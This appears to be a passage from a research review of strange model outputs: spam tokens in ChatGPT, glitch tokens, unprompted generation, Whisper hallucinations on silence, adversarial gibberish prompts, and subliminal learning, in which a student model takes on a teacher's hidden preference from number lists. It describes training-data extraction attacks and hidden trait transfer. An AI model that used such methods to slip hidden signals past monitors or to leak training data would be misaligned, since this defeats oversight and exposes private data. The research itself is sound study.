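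By mid-August the phrases had spread to the titles ChatGPT gives to conversations, according to *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* ("Why does ChatGPT keep putting pornography and gambling ads in titles?"), a 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr). By September they appeared less often in titles and had almost vanished from the answers.

The phrases are known to be in the vocabulary. Spam repeats the same wording across many sites, and byte-pair encoding merges frequently repeated sequences into single tokens. According to ifanr, the 2025 paper *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* found that 96 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens relate to gambling, pornography or pirated video. One wrong choice of token can therefore make a model output a whole slogan. The output looks like memorised advertising copy, but the model need not have learned the slogan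 as a sentence.

OpenAI has said little. In Ryan_Rosztoczy1's thread, replies apparently from its support account confirmed that the characters were visible in a user's log and later asked for the identifiers of affected requests. ifanr reports that on 25 July OpenAI's support staff said they knew of the problem and expected future model updates to fix it. Neither statement gives a cause.

Users have proposed several explanations for the stray text. One asked *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, and others suspect hidden advertising or a contaminated dataset used late in training. Hacking and advertising are poor explanations, because the developer with the telephone assistant also saw scraps of Armenian, Georgian and program code that didn't advertise anything, and saw them at temperature 0. Some users reported seeing stray text with web search turned off, so a contaminated search result can't be the cause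 in those cases.

The vocabulary can't be enough to cause the problem either, because the same developer never saw it with GPT-4.1, which has the same vocabulary. In the Codex thread, a user who reran a task on the previous Codex model got no Chinese text, and said that the Chinese text had appeared only when the context was long. Many of the reports involve tool calls, where the model has to switch from ordinary prose to a strict format. Something about the newer models or the way they call tools probably contributes, but these reports are user complaints, not controlled comparisons.

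ifanr offers the most detailed theory. It proposes that the model that writes titles sometimes fails to stop when the title is complete. It then has to produce something, and reaches into a sort of rubbish heap of tokens that it never learned to use, most of which are spam. One title supports the first half of this idea, because it ran on into what looked like the model's private reasoning about how many words it was allowed.

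The second half is less certain. Some of the stray words had a sensible connection to the title. For example, a title about creating a comic was followed by the Kannada word for "picture", and a model would rarely choose a fitting word by accident. The examples are hand-picked, so we don't know how often this happens. The spam in the forum logs includes both a phrase for a gambling platform's general agent, which GPT-5 recognised every time in the 2025 tests, and a two-character string that it never recognised. If GPT-5.2 resembles GPT-5 in this respect, it had learned at least some of the stray tokens.

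We also don't know whether the problem is limited to OpenAI's models. ifanr says models with cleaner vocabularies have never had it, while a forum member replying to *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* says Gemini and others are affected too. Neither provides evidence. OpenAI could settle much of this by looking at the probabilities a model assigns to these tokens just before and after a tool call.

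### Lineage and imagined personas

Glitch tokens can expose a connection between two products. Soon after the first discoveries, a user noticed that the chatbot on you.com also read " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", which suggests it used an OpenAI model or something derived from one. Land and Bartolo tested this idea on closed models from the French company Mistral. The medium-sized model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Meta's Llama 2, consistent with earlier signs that Mistral had built it from Llama 2. The large model failed on tokens typical of Mistral's own open models.

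Failures on the same tokens are better evidence that two models share a vocabulary than that they share weights. A different developer trained GPT-J on different data, but it still failed to repeat 80% of the anomalous tokens found through GPT-2's vocabulary. The same wrong answer is stronger evidence that two models are related, because many wrong answers are possible and unrelated models are unlikely to both output "distribute".

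Some readers thought that glitch tokens revealed much more, and were tempted to see a hidden character in the outputs. When asked to repeat the tokens, GPT-2 XL occasionally replied that it was the most powerful entity in the universe. GPT-3's stories about " petertodd", the name of a Bitcoin developer, repeatedly turned into stories about gods, often with a deity called Leilan in his place.

In the comments on Rumbelow and Watkins' follow-up, a reader described giving GPT-3 a list of glitch tokens, with a prompt that called them a coded language something had invented to express its internal state and asked for a sentence in which the inventor described itself. GPT-3 replied with a description of a powerful being that distributes its code across the universe. After another commenter suggested replacing the tokens with something else, the reader sent the same prompt with no tokens at all,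 and GPT-3 wrote about a sentient being striving to reach its highest potential. The grand self-description came from the prompt, and the tokens contributed at most some of the vocabulary.

That control doesn't explain why " petertodd" in particular should lead to Leilan. Leilan is a character in Puzzle & Dragons, a game full of gods, so the model may have learned a weak association from training text about the game. Geometry may also play a part. In spaces with many dimensions, points near the middle of a cloud are close to nearly everything. Rumbelow and Watkins found the anomalous tokens among the nearest neighbours of almost any token they looked up, so one glitch token could lead to another without the model having learned a link between them. Because GPT-3's weights were not public, nobody outside OpenAI could check which explanation was right.

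These replies are not evidence about a model's goals, and they are a poor guide to how it reasons about ordinary text. The repairs make this fairly clear, because most of the strange behaviour disappears when the same words are encoded as familiar tokens. Glitch tokens also slightly worsen the model's predictions of the text that follows them. Tang and colleagues found that replacing the glitch token in a passage reduced the model's prediction loss on the next 32 tokens by an average of 3.8%.

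## 2023 to 2026: what models produce from empty prompts and silence

Unlike glitch tokens, which rarely appear in training, the start-of-text marker is very common because many developers put it before every training document. When a language model receives only this marker, nothing in the prompt suggests a topic, so researchers have treated the text it writes as a sample of its training data. This reasoning is sound for models trained only to predict documents, but much weaker for models later trained as assistants. Speech recognisers similarly often write text when they receive silence.

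### Why a blank start samples from the corpus

A base model is a language model that has been through only pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next token of ordinary documents. If s is the start marker, the probability that the model follows it with a document made up of the tokens x₁ to x_n is

p(x₁, …, x_n | s) = p(x₁ | s) · p(x₂ | s, x₁) · … · p(x_n | s, x₁, …, x_{n−1})

Pretraining lowers the average of −log p over the training documents. If q(x) is the share of the corpus that consists of document x, this average equals

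H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the entropy of the corpus, which doesn't depend on the model. KL(q ‖ p) measures the mismatch between q and p and is zero only when p = q. A perfectly trained base model would therefore write each kind of document as often as it appears in the corpus, and counting topics in enough samples would reveal the corpus's make-up.

This requires sampling at a temperature of 1, which draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Early informal experiments often used temperature 0, which always picks the most likely token. In 2024, the base version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters responded to its start marker with an arithmetic question. It defined p as 0.2 − 0.3, x as 0.1 + p and g as 0.1 + x, asked which of three numbers was closest to g, and correctly chose 0.1. Ordinary web pages rarely contain such drills, so a reasonable guess is that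 Meta had put exam-like questions into the pretraining data.

The output doesn't show that such questions were common, though. Suppose 1% of the documents in a corpus are copies of one licence notice and the other 99% are news articles, all different. The notice is by far the most probable single document, but about 99 of 100 random samples would be news. Taking the top token at each step similarly favours predictable text, such as questions built from a template, although it doesn't always find the most probable document.

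Results from other models gave the method mixed support. OLMo 1.7's developers described adding instruction data late in pretraining, and the model began with a coding question, as expected. JetMoE's developers described a similar step, but the model produced ordinary C code. Google's Gemma only repeated its start marker.

Models with public training data allow a better test. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched the pretraining data of two small model families, SmolLM and SmolLM2, for the passages closest in meaning to what the models wrote. They divided each similarity score by the typical score for human text from outside the training data. Unprompted text was closer to the training data than the models' continuations of human documents. Part of this gap may come from the choice of documents, which were Reddit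 posts and scientific papers from a collection the models had not trained on. The similarity of unprompted text fell in nearly all cases as the compared passages grew from 50 to 500 tokens.

Unprompted samples can contain long copied passages. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), the longest span that OLMo 3 shared with its training data averaged 53.4 tokens without a prompt, compared with 26.9 when the researchers supplied the beginning of a training document. Another model, DFM Decoder, wrote mostly Danish. It was trained on two corpora, Dynaword and the Common Pile, and 11% of its unprompted samples contained a span of at least 50 tokens from Dynaword, while 1.9% contained a span that long from the Common Pile. Copying probably depends on how often and how recently a model encountered a text, so these two percentages are not an estimate of how much each corpus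 contributed.

### What sixteen models write about

Kwon and Zou ran the largest of these studies on recent models. They wrote 36 openings in six styles:

| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Conversational softener | "Actually," |
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Let's break this down." |
| Statement | "I want to talk about something." |
| Question | "Shall we explore something?" |
| Expository | "This article presents" |
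| Punctuation only | "?" |

Each of the sixteen models, which ranged from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, produced 16,000 samples of up to 4,096 tokens. All sixteen had been trained as assistants or reasoning models, but Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, the formatting that normally marks whose turn it is. They cut each text where it began to repeat itself, had GPT-OSS-120B label the subject of the rest, and dropped the 3.8% of samples it could not label.

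| Family | Models | Mathematics and programming | Other distinctive subjects | Programming text at advanced or expert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | 51.7% | Almost no religion | 68.2% |
| Qwen | 7 | 22.7% | Multiple-choice exam questions | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 19.9% | Religion, 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama | 5 | Lowest of the four | Literature 9.1%, psychology 7.6%, philosophy 6.7% | 27.6% |

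Of GPT-OSS's samples, 27.1% were programming and 24.6% were mathematics. Its programming samples were mostly about algorithms, often written as competition problems. Llama and Qwen tended to produce basic Python, and DeepSeek tended to produce Fortran.

The original labeller was also one of the models under study, so Kwon and Zou had Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash relabel 32,768 samples. All three labellers chose the same subject for only 63.29% of the samples. They often disagreed because a text fitted two subjects, such as medicine and biology. But each classified more than half of GPT-OSS's output as mathematics or programming. The large differences between families are therefore reliable, while a gap of a percentage point or two between subjects means little. When Gemini redid Claude's difficulty ratings, GPT-OSS's output still ranked as the most advanced, but by a smaller margin.

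About 6.8% of the samples contained repetition, which Kwon and Zou define as a phrase of at least 10 characters that occurs at least five times in a row and fills at least 5% of the text. Once repetition started, it nearly always continued to the length limit. It occurred in 10.3% of Qwen's samples and 1.9% of DeepSeek's. GPT-OSS mostly repeated short formatting marks, such as those that open a block of code, whereas Qwen's repeated phrases averaged 250 characters. Polite closing phrases like "let me know" appeared in more than a quarter of the repetitive samples from both GPT-OSS and Qwen, which seems to be an effect of chat training.

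A few samples may have contained memorised data. One from Llama included working links to a person's Facebook and Instagram accounts, although most such links didn't work. One from DeepSeek repeated a mathematics problem and its solution in a file format that people use to share ChatGPT conversations. As Kwon and Zou recognise, the text alone doesn't show whether DeepSeek copied that conversation from its training data or made it up in a familiar format.

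### Why topic shares are not corpus shares

The argument from pretraining no longer applies once a developer trains the model further, because the later training rewards good answers instead of accurate predictions of documents. Suppose 5% of a corpus is mathematics and code, and later training multiplies the odds of those subjects by 20. The odds rise from 0.05/0.95 to about 1.05, so 51% of the samples would be mathematics or code. A model pretrained on a corpus with 51% mathematics and code, with no further training, would produce the same share. We therefore can't tell from GPT-OSS's 51.7% which of these two histories is closer to its own.

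Jack Morris had drawn an even larger sample in August 2025, generating 10 million texts from gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two GPT-OSS models. His further experiment suggests that later training narrowed the model's range. In *gpt-oss-20b-base*, written under the name jxm, Morris describes tuning 0.3% of the model's parameters on ordinary web text and reports that the tuned model, unlike the original, can generate arbitrary text. The tuning used at most 197 million tokens (1,500 steps of 16 sequences, each up to 8,192 tokens), while OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card puts the original pretraining data at trillions of tokens. So little extra text probably restored an ability that later training had suppressed, rather than teaching the model to write general prose from scratch. The tuned model's samples are no better a guide to OpenAI's corpus, though, because the tuning pushed them towards the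 web text Morris chose.

The opening can also determine which stage of training the output reflects. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), researchers prompted models with only the special tokens of the chat template, which developers introduce after pretraining. Many of the outputs were identical or very close to training examples from that later stage. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) uses openings such as "The" or "In" because a base model is very unsure how to continue them, so even a modest effect from later training can dominate the text. Researchers have also recovered pretraining text from chat models by getting them to repeat a word until they stop producing conversational text, an attack associated with *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023).

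*From Simulation to Enaction*, which found that chat training narrowed a model's choice of topics, also argues that the chat version settles on a topic before writing its first token. The best evidence comes from an experiment that supplied the start of an answer about haggis. The chat model was less certain how to continue after a vague request to think of a food than after a request about haggis, as though haggis conflicted with another plan. The base model showed the reverse. In another experiment, swapping the chat model's stored activations for the vague request with those for the haggis request made it wrongly report that someone else had begun its answer. This is weaker evidence of a plan, because the model may have been responding to a mismatch between its answer and a request about haggis. Whether or not the model plans, thousands of samples from it may mostly repeat its favourite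 answers.

The wording of an opening matters even without a chat template. "Let's think step by step" has no topic, but people often write it before solving a mathematics problem, and "The findings demonstrate" sounds like a scientific abstract. Kwon and Zou found more medicine and biology after the expository openings, and more mathematics and programming after the softeners, the reasoning phrases and bare punctuation. Their overall topic shares therefore depend on using six openings of each style. Their random split of the openings doesn't remove this dependence, because each half contained three openings of every style.

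Decoding settings also affect what a model produces. Kwon and Zou sampled at temperature 1 but with a top-p of 0.9, so at each step the program kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. The model would never start on a subject whose usual first words all fell in the remaining 10%. The effect of a lower temperature builds up over a text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, a base model's uncertainty stayed roughly level as it wrote at temperature 1 but fell at lower temperatures, because each predictable token made the next one more predictable.

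The length of the text can also distort the sample. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) let small models write freely from short prompts. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier could no longer infer the prompt's details, phrasing or genre from the text. For a Qwen model, it could still identify which of two languages the prompt used with 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But for each of Xiang's three scenes, between 4 and 11 of 32 Qwen texts changed language, mostly to Chinese, which Xiang calls the model's dominant mode.

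Drift of this kind can give a misleading picture of the training data. If an English text has a 10% chance of switching to Chinese in every 100 tokens, and a Chinese text has a 2% chance of switching to English, then about 83% of very long texts will be in Chinese at any given moment (0.10/0.12), even if half of them start in English. That figure comes from the switching rates and doesn't measure how many training documents were Chinese. Xiang's model had only 0.5 billion parameters, and larger models may drift less.

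Free samples are more useful for telling models apart than for describing their training data. Kwon and Zou identified the model family from a single sample with 80.4% accuracy, but the exact model with only 49.6%.

### A speech recogniser's response to silence

Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, has an encoder that converts up to 30 seconds of sound into numbers and a decoder that writes text based on them. The decoder is a language model, so silence resembles an empty prompt, though silence, unlike an empty prompt, has a correct response, which is to write nothing.

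Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran the speech recognition model Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of silence, artificial noise, and everyday sounds such as animals and machines. They excluded music and anything tagged as containing voices, and set the language to English. Whisper produced words or numbers for 40.3% of the files. These outputs included 41,231 different texts, of which 1,270 occurred more than once and made up 67% of all the outputs containing words or numbers.

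| Text | Share of all texts |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.76% |
| thanks for watching | 10.32% |
| so | 3.80% |
| thank you for watching | 2.58% |
| meow | 0.48% |
| subtitles by the amara org community | 0.46% |
| hello everyone welcome to my channel | 0.02% |

Barański and colleagues attribute many of these phrases to training on video transcripts. "Thank you" is weak evidence for this because it is common everywhere. The subtitle credit accounts for only about 560 files, but it is much stronger evidence because nobody says it aloud and it is hard to see where else Whisper could have learned it. Another frequent output credited a transcript to a named person. A rare but specific phrase can be better evidence of where training data came from than a common one.

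It is less clear why silence triggers these phrases. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) proposes that when the audio contains little evidence of speech, the decoder produces text that is likely in general. But in the table, phrases from the ends of videos are far more common than "hello everyone welcome to my channel", a typical beginning. If subtitle files often place a farewell or a credit over closing music or silence, Whisper may have learned that pairing directly. Its response to silence would then be at least partly learned, not just extrapolation. Checking this would require the training data, which OpenAI has not released.

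The kind of sound had some influence on Whisper's output, as "meow" suggests, but length had a large influence. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds, and Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the thirty-second versions. Changing a sound's length also usually changed the text, so Whisper does not reliably write the same phrase for the same sound.

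### How often it happens, and attempts to stop it

Zolkepli measured higher rates in 2026. The same version of Whisper wrote words for 61.9% of silent clips, 97.0% of music clips and 89.9% of other non-speech sounds. The silent set had only 42 clips, so the 61.9% figure is rough. The recurring phrases also appear in other languages, including "thank you for watching" in Malay and "to be continued" in Russian, which is consistent with Whisper having learned them from video subtitles.

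The rate depends heavily on how the experimenter runs the model. Zolkepli's other sounds came from a public collection called FSD50K. On a larger selection from it, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, found text for only 21.35% of clips. They used Whisper's built-in filter, which discards text when the model itself gives a high probability to there being no speech, and this probably explains much of the difference. (Their paper prints exactly the same figure for the small version of Whisper, so one of the two may be a slip.)

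The problem also occurs in recordings of real speech. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and the rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses. Here a response to a meaningless input did predict a fault in ordinary use, probably because a pause in conversation is a short piece of the same input.

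A simple remedy is to remove the silence before Whisper receives it. Barański and colleagues added non-speech sounds before or after recordings of speech, which raised the word error rate to 104.8% (it can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors). Using a separate speech detector lowered the rate to 8.0%. Deleting repetitions and phrases that Whisper is known to invent from the transcript lowered it to 17.1%, but this method also deletes "thanks for watching" when somebody really says it. Using both methods lowered the rate to 6.5%.

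Training Whisper to write nothing for non-speech audio has a similar drawback. One of the models Zolkepli tested, a Malay version whose training included such audio, wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips. But it had become less likely to write anything at all, and when a voice actually spoke the phrases Whisper usually makes up, it recovered only 41.1% of them, against 69.8% for the original. Zolkepli therefore trained new versions on both non-speech audio and synthetic recordings of the phrases. He compared 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included these recordings. The recordings reduced made-up words on real voice-free audio in 31 pairs and improved recognition of the phrases in 32.

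The best version wrote words for one of the 42 silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of the real voice-free clips, down from 99.9%. It also transcribed speech less accurately, with its average character error rate across 58 languages rising from 0.305 to 0.398.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala reduced the text Whisper makes up from non-speech sounds without changing the model's weights. They compared the decoder's activations for non-speech clips that produced text with those for clips that did not, and found the few directions along which the two groups differed most. They then removed such directions while the model ran. In the large-v3 version, they removed four from one layer. Across three sizes of Whisper and three sets of sounds, the method reduced the average rate of made-up text from 31.31% to 2.44%.

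Removing those directions also affected how Whisper handled speech. On a validation set of clear English speech, the altered large model rejected 9.69% of the recordings as containing no speech. Applying the change only when Whisper already assigned some probability to no speech lowered the rejection rate to 1.85%, and the average rate of made-up text was 3.74%. Whisper's response to silence is thus largely, but not completely, separable from its speech recognition.

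## 2024 to 2026: inputs that are noise to people but informative to models

Some inputs that look meaningless to people contain information a model can use, unlike silence and empty prompts, which contain almost nothing and leave the model to supply the content itself. Language models can answer questions about text scrambled almost beyond reading, and a network can learn to recognise digits by training only on another network's outputs on static.

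### Gibberish that produces a chosen sentence

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) picked ordinary sentences and searched for 20-token strings that would make a language model write those sentences. The search used the model's weights to decide which tokens to replace. The resulting strings look like fragments of a web page. One string, which included "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota" among scraps of code and other languages, made Llama 2 write "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, United States."

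Cherepanova and Zou counted a string as successful only if the model wrote the target word for word. Across four models, the success rate was between 30% and 71% for 200 sentences from Wikipedia, and between 13% and 35% for sentences from corporate emails. On the smaller Vicuna model, the success rate fell from 91% for targets with up to 10 tokens to below 20% for those with more than 22.

When the target was itself a random string of tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. So the gibberish pushes the model towards text that the model already gives a fairly high probability, rather than simply dictating the output.

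The experimenters also tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They found strings that made it produce 36% of 60 sentences about the books, compared with 66% for the original model. The 36% does not by itself show that knowledge of the books survived, because the experimenters supplied the sentences, and a search might reach some fluent sentences about Harry Potter even in a model that had never seen the books. The difference between the two models is better evidence, since it suggests that the training made those sentences less probable.

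The strings do have some structure. On average, about two of the 20 tokens came from the target sentence, though strings that shared more tokens with their target were not significantly more successful. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the targets, and strings for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". The search had no information about where the sentences came from, so these words must reflect associations in the model, just as the red stitching in Nguyen and colleagues' "baseball" image must have come from AlexNet. Some failed strings still produced text on a related subject. One that was meant to produce a sentence about a Russian pop group's album made Vicuna describe an album by a different Russian band.

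Removing or replacing one token stopped more than 70% of the strings from working, and removing the punctuation stopped 97%. The word-for-word standard exaggerates this fragility, because it counts an answer on the right subject but in different words as a failure. Even so, a missing bracket should hardly affect a model that was only picking out keywords. The strings' exact effect seems to depend on both real associations and accidents of one model's weights.

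### Scrambled text that models can answer from

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make a stronger claim, in a title that echoes Ilyas and colleagues' work on images. They start with an ordinary passage S and look for a noisy string x from which models can reconstruct it. The search maximises

Σ log P_M(S | x, t)

where P_M is the probability that model M gives to the original passage, and t is a task such as translating x into natural language. The sum covers two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, so the string can't rely entirely on the quirks of one. The search starts from the passage's own words, shuffled and mixed with exclamation marks, and replaces one token at a time.

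Duan and colleagues then asked models plain-English questions about 100 noisy passages and 100 noisy versions of simple arithmetic problems. The passages contained invented facts, so the models could not have memorised them. The table shows average accuracy for five models that were not used in the search, including GPT-4o.

| Version of the passage | Invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
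| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Words shuffled, exclamation marks added | 54% | 27% |
| Noisy version from the search | 80% | 54% |

The strings clearly transfer between models, but it is less clear why. The models may have learned something like a wider language than the one people use, or they may infer the rest from the surviving keywords.

There is good evidence that the model relies on keywords. In one problem, a girl collects 7 starfish with 5 arms each and a seastar with 14. The noisy version is full of junk such as "algebra dinner", but it keeps all three numbers, the girl's name and the words "starfish", "seastar" and "arms". When Duan and colleagues deleted tokens one at a time, the tokens shared with the original passage generally had the largest effect on the model's final activations. A search that could not use the original words worked much less well. If the noisy text belonged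 to a wider language, that search would presumably have found other ways to say "starfish".

Keywords can't be the whole explanation, though, because the shuffled passages contain every original word and models did much worse on them. The search must have added something, perhaps hints about which words belong together. Duan and colleagues also compared their strings with a keyword baseline, which kept the 70% of tokens with the most influence on the model. Four models scored 12% to 25% on the baseline and 41% to 75% on the noisy strings. The comparison is not entirely fair, because in the printed example the baseline deleted the number 14, which is needed to count the arms.

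They also fine-tuned three models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, with the instructions turned into noisy strings. In head-to-head comparisons with models tuned on the readable instructions, these models won 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of the time. However, the answers in the training data were still in plain language, and a model can learn a lot from those alone. On a collection of standard benchmarks, Llama-3-8B scored 55.7% after tuning with readable instructions, 54.7% with noisy instructions and 51.6% with no instructions. The gap between noisy instructions and none was larger for Llama-3-70B, which scored 74.8% with them and 63.1% without any.

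The best evidence that models use more than keywords comes from arithmetic. Models trained on noisy problems solved 31.8% of new noisy problems, while models trained on readable versions solved 20.6%. The noisy strings must share regularities that a model can learn, although learning to ignore a certain kind of junk would produce the same gain. On balance, keywords and the models' ability to put them back in order explain most of the results. Duan and colleagues tested only models, so we don't know how many of the questions a patient person could answer.

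### Learning digits from static

In Li and colleagues' experiment, a student network learned to classify digits by copying a teacher's responses to static, which has no keywords to recover. Cloud and colleagues introduced the experiment in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated it 100 times with different random seeds.

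The teacher and student networks each have two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no task. The teacher was trained on 50,000 labelled MNIST images, using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and was trained on 60,000 images of static to match the teacher's three spare outputs. It then classified an average of 55.28% of real digits correctly, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

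A short calculation shows how this can happen. Call the shared initial weights θ₀, and suppose the teacher takes one small training step d on digits, so its weights become θ₀ + d. For an image of static, the spare outputs change by approximately Jd, where J is a table of how much each spare output changes with each weight. The student still has the weights θ₀, so Jd is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. One step of gradient descent to close that gap changes the student's weights by

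s = η JᵀJ d

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two steps is

d · s = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. Suppose there are two weights and one spare output, with d = (3, 1), J = (1, 2) and η = 0.1. Then Jd = 5, the student's step is (0.5, 1), and its overlap with d is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. Because d is the direction that reduces the digit error fastest, any small step with a positive overlap also reduces that error.

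The argument fails if the student has different initial weights, because most of the gap between the outputs then comes from the difference in starting points. There is no particular reason to expect that closing this gap would move the student along d. This fits Li and colleagues' control, in which a student with different initial weights did no better than guessing.

Real training takes many steps, and the calculation covers only one. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured the alignment throughout the student's training, about 300 steps. The direction that improved the copying also reduced the digit error on 78% of steps. The alignment was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions. They then removed the part of each step that reduced the digit error. The student copied the spare outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%. This is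 strong evidence that the alignment causes the learning, though the 10.14% figure may slightly overstate the effect because they left in place the steps that made the student worse at digits.

Li and colleagues traced the transfer of knowledge to the student's hidden layer. When only that layer could change, accuracy reached 73.11%, almost the same as with normal training. When only the weights of the spare outputs could change, accuracy stayed at 8.37%, the score of an untrained network. Accuracy also rose as they added spare outputs, and levelled off at between five and ten.

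So a network's responses to static can contain knowledge of a task that no person reading them would see. The teacher's three output numbers for a square of static look arbitrary, and someone who examined thousands of these outputs might reasonably conclude they were unrelated to digits. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), which studies the effect in classical and quantum models, calls such outputs a "rich fingerprint" of the teacher.

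The experiment also supports part of the bridging assumption, since the same weights shape the response to static and classify digits. But it doesn't show which features the teacher uses.

The student learned more from copying the teacher's outputs on noise than on real digits. Li and colleagues explain that noise excites the network in many more directions, so matching the teacher on noise constrains more of the student's weights. Images with shuffled pixels transferred less than real digits did, so inputs that look random to a person don't always work better.

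### From digits to favourite animals

In the language-model version, the teacher writes the meaningless text. A researcher tells the teacher that it loves cats, asks it to continue lists of numbers, and fine-tunes a student on the results. When Li and colleagues did this with a Qwen model, the student named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers before training and 91.1% after. When the numbers came from a teacher without that instruction, the student did so in 2.9% of answers after training.

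Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the teacher and student do not strictly have to be copies of the same model, although early results had suggested they did. In experiments with small models, mostly from the Pythia family, they trained many students under each condition and counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

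| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Some of the signal is also simpler than it seemed, because it lies in how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo counted how often the teacher began its answers with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia models, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In OLMo models they produced only 5% to 36%, and earlier studies of chat models had found that similar changes removed most of the effect. At least in some models, then, a person could detect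 by counting that something was different about the numbers, but could not tell that it concerned cats.

### Why numbers can transmit a preference

According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the instruction to love cats works mainly by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's activations. This slightly alters the lists the teacher writes, and a student trained on them learns to add a similar vector. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote, the transfer almost disappeared. Cancelling the change that training had made along the student's own vector removed more than half of its new preference. As this explanation predicts, students usually picked up a preference for the animals whose vectors strongly shifted the original model's preference (a correlation of 0.752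 across 16 animals).

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, examine the link between the animal a teacher model loves and the numbers it writes. A teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, or the link might be an accident of the weights. They added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a learned association but create more accidental ones. The transfer of the preference became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model, which favours the accidental explanation. However, they ran only one version of this test and acknowledge that it doesn't prove that accidental links cause the effect in the unaltered models.

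The two papers disagree about teachers that receive an instruction. Hadley and Gultepe found that students of these teachers did not learn anything like a steering vector, and that a single vector trained directly on the numbers did not transmit the preference. Training a single vector worked very well when the teacher had been steered with a vector. The papers mostly used different models, which may explain the disagreement, but a single vector can't yet be considered the general mechanism.

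Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, complicate the idea that the process ignores meaning. They measured how a student's preferences changed for 30 related options at once. A teacher that loved emerald, for example, could raise the student's probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". Some other option gained more than the teacher's own in 75% of 900 tests. If the gains were random, this would happen 97% of the time (29 in 30), so the teacher's own option came first more often than chance would predict. More tellingly, the gains were concentrated among similar options in all 30 experimental conditions.

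These findings are easier to reconcile than they look. "Emerald" and "green" probably shift a model's activations in similar directions. If accidental features of the weights turn similar shifts into similar changes in the numbers, related preferences will be passed on together, even though the numbers have nothing to do with colour.

None of this necessarily applies to the digit experiment. Blank and colleagues found the effect in language models only when they used optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight and trained a small add-on instead of all the weights. The digit version needs neither. Tang, Anand and Paulo produced the effect in a Pythia model by training every weight with plain gradient descent, so neither condition is always necessary in language models. The gradient argument explains the digit result well, but nobody has an account that fits all the evidence from language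 models.

### Putting the hidden content into words

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (September 2026), Hu, Koyejo and Potts tried to recover the hidden instruction from the numbers by searching for the instruction that makes the original model most likely to write those lists. In theory, the best answer is the instruction the teacher received, for the same reason that a perfectly trained base model would match its corpus.

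The SALVE method first trains a "soft prompt", a set of 128 embeddings that need not correspond to any words. It then asks the model to repeat its instructions, builds the answer sentence by sentence, and keeps the sentences that best predict the numbers. The paper compares SALVE with several other searches on data for four animals.

| Instruction given to the model | Loss on new lists | Instructions that name the animal | Model chooses the animal |
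|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | n/a | 98% |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| Found by GBDA, a rival search | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| None | 0.523 | n/a | 4% |

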